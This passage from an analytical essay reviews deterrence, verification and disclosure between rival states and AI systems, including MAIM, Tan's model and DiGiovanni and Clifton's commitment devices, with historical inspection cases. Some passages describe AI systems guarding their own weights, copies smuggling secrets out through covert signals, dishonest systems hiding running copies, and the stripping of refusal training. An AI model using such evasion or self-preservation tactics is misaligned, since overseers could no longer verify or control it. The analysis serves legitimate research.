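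Hendrycks and colleagues could reply by pointing to the top of their escalation ladder, where states threaten targets unrelated to AI. A victim could use such threats to deter sabotage. But in their paper these threats are mainly a way to stop a dangerous project, while a state that had kept its word would need them to protect an innocent one.

All of this assumes that the laggard wants to attack. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then follow quickly. Sabotage would then destroy research that China hoped to copy, and exposure would affect the risk of theft more than the risk of war.

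An AI system that has only its weights and the chips they run on is in a much worse position than a nuclear state. If two such systems revealed the locations of all their weights and chips, they would be like two countries whose only weapons were missiles in known silos, and each would have a strong reason to attack first.

### If sabotage stops working

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider what would happen if it became hard. As AI projects become more important, governments and companies will probably guard them better, and a developer might set large numbers of AI systems to finding and fixing flaws in its own software. Better surveillance could also expose saboteurs inside a project. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be a missile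 strike, and a government would have to choose between accepting its rival's project and risking nuclear war.

This objection assumes that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows whether it will, but they note that cyberattacks have seldom caused severe and precisely targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. The objection would also hold if sabotage still worked but only delayed a project slightly, or if it worked for one side and not the other.

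They describe a standoff of this kind going wrong when one government starts to hide its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that the work is taking place in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at it. The mistake would come from too little information, so the example also supports openness about what data centres are doing. It does not support disclosing only their locations, since the rival already knows where the building is.

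Another of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections concerns the claim that large data centres are impossible to hide. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, chips keep improving, and engineers are learning to spread training over many sites. A developer may eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced models without a huge data centre, and MAIM would then lose its most visible targets. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not stop it, and that escalation would be quite plausible if rivals did not settle their differences in the meantime.

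Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this. They never meant the standoff to last for decades. While it lasts, a state that wants the benefits of more capable AI has an incentive to accept verification, because that lowers the risk that its rivals will sabotage the project. They also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that AI inspectors might help once development no longer needs such large sites. These inspectors could report whether a site was breaking the rules and reveal nothing else. If the inspectors failed, MAIM would have gained some time, but the rivals would end the standoff much less able to monitor each other.

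Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. They believe racing to build AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. They would take deterrence most seriously if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close.

### A race in which the loser cannot retaliate

Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), models a race between two states that must each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other state receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

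First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of catastrophe, D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a state prefers. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π]. But deploying is worth the risk in itself only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", because in it each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off.

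Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 100 and the loser gets nothing, so S is 0. The two values are then 20 and 120. If AGI is worth 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the first value would still be 20 and the second would rise to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe would widen the suicide region.

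Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race, waiting gives no protection, and Tan concludes that there is no credible threat of a second strike. This conclusion depends on his assumption that S is close to zero. He expects the winner to dominate the loser in every field, including militarily, which would leave the loser unable to retaliate. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the loser would keep at least its independence, and S should probably be well above zero. In the example, if the loser kept 40% of the value, neither state would want to go first when AGI was worth 60.

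The model also leaves out attacks on a rival's data centres. Its players can only deploy or wait, whereas in MAIM a state sabotages its rival before either can deploy. Suppose one of the states in the example could stop its rival's project for good, without retaliation, and then choose not to deploy. If it lost less than 30 by doing this, it would do better than if it deployed or came second. Tan's result therefore does not refute MAIM, and it suggests that fear of catastrophe alone would not stop the race, which is one reason a rival might turn to sabotage.

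According to Tan, both sides in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon could hold back if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeded the advantage of being first. The players in that model choose before a race has begun, whereas Tan's are already racing. This difference would be a reason to agree on openness early.

Tan's discussion of verification supports the same conclusion, although his equations do not include monitoring. Early in a race, a leader that can see its rival is years behind can spend time on safety. Near the end, the laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system in response. Under MAIM, it might launch an attack. Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the gains, since a state that expects a large share has less to fear from coming second.

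### Rivals that nobody has seen

MAIM involves a few rivals who know about each other. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) instead considers an agent that has located one other agent but cannot know who else is watching. It can strike the other agent, collaborate with it, or do neither. The problem comes from the "dark forest" argument, made famous by a Liu Cixin novel, that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. The problem also applies to AI agents on an open network.

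In one example, the located agent is certain to attack. If nobody else acts, striking first gives an expected survival of 2.63 periods out of three, compared with 1.91 for neither striking nor collaborating. But an unseen third party might punish the strike or help an agent that had held back. Striking remains the better choice, whatever one believes third parties might do, only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5%. Dam proves that, without further assumptions about the unseen agents, this limit is below one half for striking, collaborating and doing neither. Advice based only on the known rival is therefore unreliable when unseen agents are reasonably likely to act.

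Agents in Dam's model have no option to disclose themselves, so the result does not show whether they should. It does weaken the claim that a located target will always invite attack, because an attacker may reveal itself to others by striking. Dam also constructs a case that proves exposure can help. A strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A stronger enemy is then somewhat less likely to find the agent still there, which is enough for that enemy to prefer another target, and the agent's expected survival rises from 1.97 to 4.87 periods out of seven. The case depends, though, on a particular arrangement of enemies that no real agent could count on.

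The possibility of unseen rivals makes a register of sites more dangerous for governments. A state may be willing to show its data centres to a rival that has data centres of its own to lose, but that rival could leak the list or lose it to hackers. A terrorist group with no data centres could then use the list to attack the sites without fearing sabotage in return.

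## The view that rivals can show strength or intentions and hide weaknesses

A government would much rather prove only the facts that a settlement depends on than file a register that a rival could also use as a list of targets. In Clifton's example, a party has two secrets. One is its military strength, θ, which determines its chance p(θ) of winning a war, and the other is what it wants to hide, v. For an AI rival, θ might be the compute it could use in a conflict and v the location of its only backup.

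### A settlement that depends on one secret

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, present a small model of war in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 can make a surprise attack on either place whether or not there is a war. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it does not attack on a guess.

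Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and 60% if it is strong, so it will accept an offer of 20 if it is weak but no less than 50 if it is strong. Country 1 thinks there is only a 25% chance that its rival is strong. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when its rival is weak and expects 40 − 10 = 30 from the war that follows when its rival is strong. Its average payoff from the low offer is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5, so it offers 20. DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula implies that country 1 will make the low offer as long as it puts the chance of a strong rival below 60%.

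Now suppose that country 2 really is strong. There are three ways it could disclose this:

- **Partial disclosure.** Country 2 proves θ and keeps v to itself. Country 1 sees that a low offer would mean war and offers 50 instead. It never learns where the weak point is, and it doesn't need to, because only θ affects the terms.
- **Full disclosure.** Inspectors who assess the army also discover the weak point. If a surprise attack there would cost country 2 15, it ends up with 50 − 15 = 35. It expects 50 from fighting with its secret intact, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.
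- **Conditional disclosure.** Country 2 reveals both secrets, but only after country 1 has bound itself to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. In Clifton's version the two sides replace the war with a lottery that has the same odds and costs nothing. Country 2 then expects 60 instead of 50, and country 1 expects 40 instead of 30.

Country 1 has to agree to conditional terms before it knows whether its rival is strong. If it promises 60 to a rival that proves its strength and 20 to one that does not, it expects to keep 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. This is slightly more than it expects from gambling, so both sides have a reason to accept.

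Partial disclosure is the safest of the three because it requires no promise from the other side. But in this example it leaves country 2 with 50, no more than it expected from a war. Country 1 makes the only offer, and once it knows the least that its rival will accept, it offers that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of games in which the informed party has the same reason to keep some information private. In some outcomes of these games, that party does worse than if it could prove nothing. A state also needs enough bargaining power to gain from proving its strength.

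### Why silence usually looks like weakness

A party that can safely prove its strength may have little choice but to do so. Suppose country 2's chance of winning is equally likely to be 60%, 50%, 40% or 30%, and everyone knows it can prove the true figure. If it says nothing, country 1 assumes the average, 45%. Country 2 would then rather show its evidence if its chance is 60% or 50%. That leaves 40% and 30%, which average 35%, so it would also show its evidence at 40%. It has nothing to gain from doing so at 30%, so country 1 can infer that figure from its silence. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981.

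If unravelling worked for AI rivals, they would declare their total compute without a treaty. But it fails when proof of strength also exposes a dangerous vulnerability. A strong country then stays silent for fear of attack, a weak one stays silent for fear of harsh terms, and their rival can't tell them apart. American officials who took Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons reasoned as if only a country with something to hide had a reason to stay silent.

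A 2014 theorem by Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues, which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, helps explain the failure. It guarantees unravelling if the types of player who would like to pass for one another do not form a circle. Strength alone forms no circle, because the weak would like to pass for strong but the strong do not want to pass for weak. The location of a weak point does form one, because a country vulnerable in the north would like its enemy to believe it is vulnerable in the south, and a country vulnerable in the south would like the opposite.

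A country may still prove its strength if doing so exposes only a small weakness. If a strong country expects a payoff of 50 from war and 60 from bargaining after it proves its strength, it would accept exposing a weakness that lowered the 60 to 55, but not one that lowered it to 45. Unravelling can also fail because proof is expensive, or because the rival is unsure whether the silent party has any way to prove its claim. That uncertainty probably applies to AI today. Methods for verifying claims about AI are still immature, so a government that has not proved how much compute it owns may have no accepted way to do it.

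Sometimes θ and v are too closely connected for partial disclosure to work. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors have camped on a mountain, and the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. Their enemy will send paratroopers, and the village wants them to land as far from the camp as possible. Warriors low on the mountain prefer to say nothing, because an enemy that does not know where they are will land higher up. With the parameter values that DiGiovanni and Clifton choose, only about the toughest 38% of possible armies reveal themselves. The enemy demands all the territory from the others, who fight. An AI rival could face a similar problem if most of its strength came from one enormous data centre, since an attacker that knew its total strength could infer what size of building to look for.

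### What binding promises would make possible

Conditional disclosure depends on a promise not to misuse the information, which state A could not make in Coe and Vaynman's model. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the peer-reviewed version of their work, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) examine what rivals could achieve if such promises were binding. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that sets what the player does and to whom it discloses its private information, depending on the other players' devices. For example, a player's rule could be to disclose everything and accept the settlement if the other side has submitted the agreed device, and otherwise to disclose nothing and fight.

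They prove that with these devices almost any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. The only condition is that each player expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Every efficient outcome that meets this condition qualifies, so private information never makes war unavoidable between players who have such devices.

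In the proof, if one player submits a different device, the others share their secrets among themselves, tell the deviator nothing and punish it as harshly as they can. The deviator ends up with no more than its guaranteed minimum, so it has no reason to deviate. The others have to keep it ignorant because a player that knew their secrets might be able to avoid the punishment.

The result needs strong assumptions:

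- All players begin with the same probabilities about one another's secrets.
- A player can stay silent, but it can't forge evidence.
- The devices can read one another, and nobody can override them afterwards.
- Everyone sees the same trustworthy random signal, which lets them hold a lottery.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, that players can prove their secrets. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can bind themselves but cannot prove their secrets, and her equilibria must give nobody a reason to lie. An offer of 60 to any country that calls itself strong fails that test, because a weak country would call itself strong too. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no existing institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability their theorem requires, and they present it as an ideal to work towards.

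Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Suppose the two countries always held a lottery at the true odds, whether country 2 was weak or strong. Country 1 would expect 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5, which is less than the 67.5 it expects from gambling without the devices. This could still be an equilibrium, because country 2 could use its device to threaten to reject every offer, and rejection would leave country 1 with only 52.5. But country 1 would be better off without the devices. A country that benefits from its rival's inability to prove its strength may therefore not help the rival prove it.

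A device that cooperates only with an exact match could also reject a peaceful rival that had written its program differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart does. Two of these programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small chance of stopping and cooperating regardless, which includes disclosing its secrets. If that chance is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. That gain is small in the single encounter their model covers. But a rival that could open a hundred separate negotiations would have roughly a 63% chance of getting this unconditional cooperation at least once, and a single disclosure is enough to reveal where a backup is.

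### Copies that inspect each other

An AI system that shares its code to prove how it will behave may expose secrets stored in the same code. Developers could try to keep the secrets in a separate module. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest a secure box into which each system places a copy of itself. Inside, the copies can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. They work out what the two commitment devices would do and report only that to the originals. If either copy tries to send out information that the other side's device has blocked from disclosure, the box deletes its contents.

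In the war example, both copies would learn θ and v, and the only message to leave the box would be that country 2 gets 60, which is something governments have no equivalent for. Vaynman worried that a host can confiscate a human inspector's notes but not her memories. Deleting an inspector that is only a copy would solve that problem.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show that the code a system hands over is the code that governs it. A dishonest system could submit a peaceful version of itself while the original followed other plans, or while a hidden copy waited to start up later. The rival could check by reading the code directly from the machines that run the system, but it would have to know where those machines are, which may be the secret the box was supposed to protect. A third party that hosted both systems could vouch for the copies, but it would know both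 locations.

A genuine copy might also be unreadable. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers with no clear structure, so one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input. Their agents instead act through short programs, which language models can read and respond to. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a small grid world where agents gather food together, but it falls far short of reading a large model's intentions from its weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

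Somebody also has to build and house the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton say their scheme needs no mediator because the copies make all the decisions, but both sides would have to trust the hardware as much as they would a mediator. If the box ran on one side's machines, that side might read its rival's weights from memory while the copies were talking, and could then test attacks on them in private until one worked. Two governments might build a box together on neutral ground and check every part, but this would be harder for two AI systems that relied on people for their hardware. Cryptography may make some meetings unnecessary, for instance through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

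The remaining difficulty is controlling what information leaves the box. Country 1 can infer from a settlement of 60 that its rival is strong, which is harmless, since country 2 wanted to prove that. But country 1's copy, having read v, may try to smuggle it out through any choice it is free to make. If it can choose among ten acceptable settlements, its choice can identify one of ten sites. Even the deletion of the box could be a signal, because the copy could provoke deletion if the weak point was in the north and avoid it if the weak point was in the south. A fixed formula that calculated the settlement from θ would remove most of this freedom. That should be feasible for a bargain over a single number, but much less so for a treaty with many clauses.

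### Why capable AI systems might still fail to disclose

Clifton is fairly optimistic that advanced AI systems could prove things to one another better than people can, but gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. One is competitive pressure. Systems that start out opaque to each other might have to redesign themselves, or build more transparent successors, before they could disclose anything. If that took a long time, a system that stopped to do it could fall dangerously behind.

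Another reason is that an AI system might be able to start a destructive conflict well before it can examine a rival's inner workings or build a trustworthy successor. Until then, it would be little better than a human government at solving these problems. The third reason is that some facts may be too complicated to prove. A very complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it would be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

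The first two seem more urgent than the third, which Clifton illustrates with AI civilisations in the far future. Both apply early on, when rivals are least sure of each other and have had the least time to build anything like a secure box.

Better disclosure would also not prevent conflicts caused by incompatible commitments. Suppose two AI systems each commit, before they meet, to accepting no less than 60 out of 100. Even if they then prove everything about themselves, no settlement will be acceptable to both. Clifton suggests that systems could make their commitments conditional, so that a clash triggers a further round of bargaining. But the ability to make firmer commitments would let systems bind themselves to threats as well as treaties, and Clifton warns that a modest improvement in this ability could make conflict worse overall.

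### Signals of restraint

Intentions need a different approach from strength because they can change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to develop far more powerful AI than anyone else. Other governments might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. But a government that believed in it might start a war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival.

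One way is to send costly signals, which they divide into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek. The last column of the table is an inference from the examples.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example | What an attacker learns about targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Nothing |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money or mobilising troops | Nothing from spending alone; perhaps where the troops are |
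| Instalment cost | In the future, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Where the base is |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Handing assets to a third party | Where those assets are, if they are physical |

In Patell and Guest's model, sunk and instalment costs are almost useless for showing restraint. Suppose that an aggressive United States would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 100. The aggressive government would therefore give up anything the restrained one would, so a rival couldn't tell them apart by what they gave up.

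Tying hands and reducible costs can reassure a rival because the sender loses something only if it exploits its advantage. If that loss is at least 100 in the example, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know. These signals work by changing a government's incentives, and they may leave its real intentions hidden.

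A penalty that large is much harder to find. A government that breaks a public pledge may lose support at home, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated them might not care. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger.

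They also describe a type-shift problem, in which a restrained government may not stay restrained. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once they can dominate everyone else. Suppose a rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 200 if the United States later crushed it. The rival then does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of such a change. The danger should be smaller when the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to restrain an aggressive government as well.

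### Guarantees, hostages and locks

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to crush its rivals, even if it later wanted to. For example, the United States could build AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that reliably refused to help design them. If rivals believed the guarantee, they would not need to know what the United States intended.

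To believe it, they would have to check every powerful AI system they knew about and satisfy themselves that there were no others. Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute across the United States. An attacker would probably learn more about targets from this than from any of their other proposals, although rivals might find ways to count chips without learning where they are. The checks would also have to continue, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even a model that never helped with weapons might make scientific discoveries that somebody else could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits.

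Escrow exposes much less. A state hands something valuable to a third party and loses it if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

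The host would know where these chips were, and a rival could probably find out, but the owner would choose which chips to expose and could keep the rest elsewhere. It would be difficult to make the deposit large enough. A government that stood to gain 100 from aggression would have to leave more than 100 in escrow, and powerful AI might make any quantity of chips or money seem small. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. These would also be useless to a military planner. An aggressive state might try to take its deposit back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its victim at the same time.

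Patell and Guest also discuss locks on the weapons themselves. Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Automatic degradation disables the owner's assets if the owner strikes first, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. Neither has to reveal a location, but both could create a new weakness. A rival that learned how a shield detects an attack might find a way to attack without unlocking it. A rival that could fake evidence of a first strike could make the United States switch off its own data centres. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to fool because it only has to detect the missile's location.

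These mechanisms are all speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. They also list smaller steps that the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the loopholes that let a president hide covert action from most of its members. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. None of these steps would reveal any locations to an attacker. Each is weak on its own, and new rules about AI weapons might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

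### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve in the worst case, where adversaries are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. They think restraint may still be possible then, with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. It becomes more feasible when adversaries are unsure, as they probably would be.

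In the earlier example, a rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 200 if the United States crushed it, so it should hold back as long as it puts the chance of being crushed at 10% or less. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to persuade it through signals of restraint that the chance of using that advantage is at most 10%. But if the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, then a 40% chance of the United States using it is low enough, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Small measures that would achieve nothing if the rival were certain of the advantage might be enough in this case.

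But a leader that proved how far ahead it was would remove some of the doubt that makes small measures sufficient. In the war example, country 2 gained by proving its strength because country 1 had underestimated it and hoped to take advantage. A rival that fears falling permanently behind might treat the same proof as a reason to attack sooner. A state therefore has to judge whether its rival is hoping to take advantage or afraid of falling behind before showing its strength, and it may judge wrongly.

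### What states and AI systems could each do

States can more easily send signals that rely on institutions. Without opening a data centre to rivals, they can pass laws, make public pledges that at least some voters care about, and leave assets with other countries. But they cannot let a rival read their intentions directly, and their governments change. In the near future, their most useful signals are probably those that require little sacrifice, aimed at rivals who are still uncertain. Holding chips abroad is a possible next step if fear of a preventive war grows.

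Publishing model specifications and accepting outside oversight may do little to help a laboratory reassure a foreign government, which might assume that the laboratory's own government could take over the model. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

An AI system has no voters to punish it, and its reputation matters only while it expects to need others' cooperation. Escrow would be risky for a system that has only its weights and chips, because a deposit large enough to be convincing might include most of what it needs to survive. The system's advantages are that it can be copied and that a rival might one day be able to read it. A reading would stay accurate as long as the weights stayed the same, an assurance no government can offer. But if a developer can retrain the system,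 the rival also has to trust the developer.

Two AI systems that controlled their own development could go further. Clifton mentions a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both then handed over their chips and shut down, neither would have to worry that the other might change its mind. But each would still need a way to know that the other had not kept a copy running elsewhere.

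## Whether inspections have helped attackers in the past

Governments have often refused inspections for fear that a rival would use the findings against them, a fear that can be sincere but mistaken. Four cases help show how often inspectors have learned something useful to an attacker, and whether anyone used it: Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms conferences between the world wars, the INF Treaty of 1987 and Iran's nuclear programme.

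### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and sent inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that it had. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running Saddam's personal security. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

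Inspectors could hardly carry out their searches without learning how Saddam protected himself. He had good reason to worry about this, since the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents, and he had already survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. On captured recordings of his meetings, he and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings are strong evidence that the fear was real, because Saddam was not speaking to a foreign audience.

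How the United States used its access is less certain. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters and opposition groups. If so, the inspections helped an attacker, but the attack was an attempted coup.

The claim that inspectors helped choose bombing targets concerns the American and British strikes on Iraq in December 1998. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported on 15 December that Iraq had not cooperated fully, and the bombing began the next day. Over four days, American and British forces flew 650 sorties and fired 425 Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Pentagon figures published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The American commander said the strikes had significantly damaged 85% of their targets.

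The charge that UNSCOM had aided the Pentagon's targeting appeared within days of the December raids, for instance in *Controversy mounts over role of UN inspectors in Iraq* (WSWS, 1998), on a socialist news site. A later article, WSWS (1999), reported that UNSCOM inspectors in Baghdad had been eavesdropping electronically on the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Office, which became the main targets of the raids. According to the same article, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, Rolf Ekeus, complained to the CIA's director in September 1996 that the agency was not sharing what the eavesdropping produced, and in March 1998 the CIA took over the operation and automated it, so it no longer needed UNSCOM's help.

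If this account is right, the bombers hit the same units that the inspectors had listened to. That makes it plausible that the 1998 strikes used inspection data, but doesn't prove it. The United States had reason to attack these units anyway, and its aircraft had been patrolling more than 60% of Iraq for years. WSWS is also a partisan source, and neither article traces a particular target to a particular intercept.

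The eavesdropping also went well beyond what Iraq had chosen to disclose. The danger came from people and equipment that did more than inspect. A government that let a rival install monitoring devices in its data centres would worry about the same thing.

The American officials who took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt had some reason to. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. It suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the work was continuing, and Coe and Vaynman write that the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, the lack of direct evidence did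 not reassure the agencies.

How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose officials start with even odds that Iraq still has a weapons programme. They assume a guilty Iraq would refuse full inspections 95% of the time and an innocent one only 10% of the time. After a refusal, they should be about 90% sure that Iraq is guilty. But if an innocent Iraq that feared a coup would refuse 80% of the time, the same refusal should leave them only about 54% sure. Some intelligence analysts did point out that Saddam might be protecting his regime.

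Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, he would have had no reason to refuse them and the 2003 war would not have happened. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion at modest cost, as evidence that inspectors could have established whether Iraq had banned weapons programmes. But the Survey Group worked in Iraq after the United States had overthrown its government, which was what Saddam had feared. Even if he had felt safe from a coup, he might also have wanted to keep inspectors away from Iraq's scientists if he hoped to restart the programmes one day.

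### The conferences between the wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspecting one another. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" if anyone started building one. A government might make a ship slightly heavier than the treaties allowed without being caught, but the Admiralty thought this would matter little.

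Armies and air forces were much harder to limit. British officials noted that Germany would have potential soldiers as long as it had men of military age, and that conscription gave France a large supply of trained mechanics for its air force. Factories that made civilian aircraft could also switch quickly to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with some of these problems. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials believed the supervision worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces because it needed to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, but Britain refused to accept them on its own territory.

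British cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933 explain why. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could tolerate this only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Much of the British worry was about France. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise once it saw how little Britain had. American officials feared something closer to inspections helping an attacker, namely that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

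An honest count of Britain's stocks could therefore have harmed the country even if it had not included any locations. A government with far fewer working AI chips than its rivals assumed would have a similar reason to refuse a count.

These inspections never took place, so no rival had the chance to misuse the findings. The evidence of British fear is good, because ministers and officials were writing to each other in confidence. The Admiralty may still have exaggerated, because it had an interest in persuading the cabinet to pay for new stocks. The papers also don't show what France or Japan would have done with the information.

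Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the powers limited ships and not armies because they wanted to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little support for this explanation in conference transcripts or in the internal British and American papers they examined. Governments did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

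### The INF Treaty

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were small, and their mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with the missiles.

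Both governments had long worried about what inspectors might learn by accident. In 1951 CIA analysts tried to work out which side would gain more "collateral" information from a general inspection scheme, such as the quality of the other's weapons and training. They expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, but thought the United States would benefit more from seeing inside such a closed society. In a top secret 1963 paper, American analysts judged that the main Soviet objection to inspections was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and make a counterforce first strike more effective. This is good evidence of what American analysts thought the Soviets feared, but only indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders thought.

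The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections because it expected the Americans to use them to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. As a treaty came closer, American officials also turned against the idea. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, where they might have learned about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial methods. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. American negotiators had sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have considered safe for their own country, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and look unreasonable.

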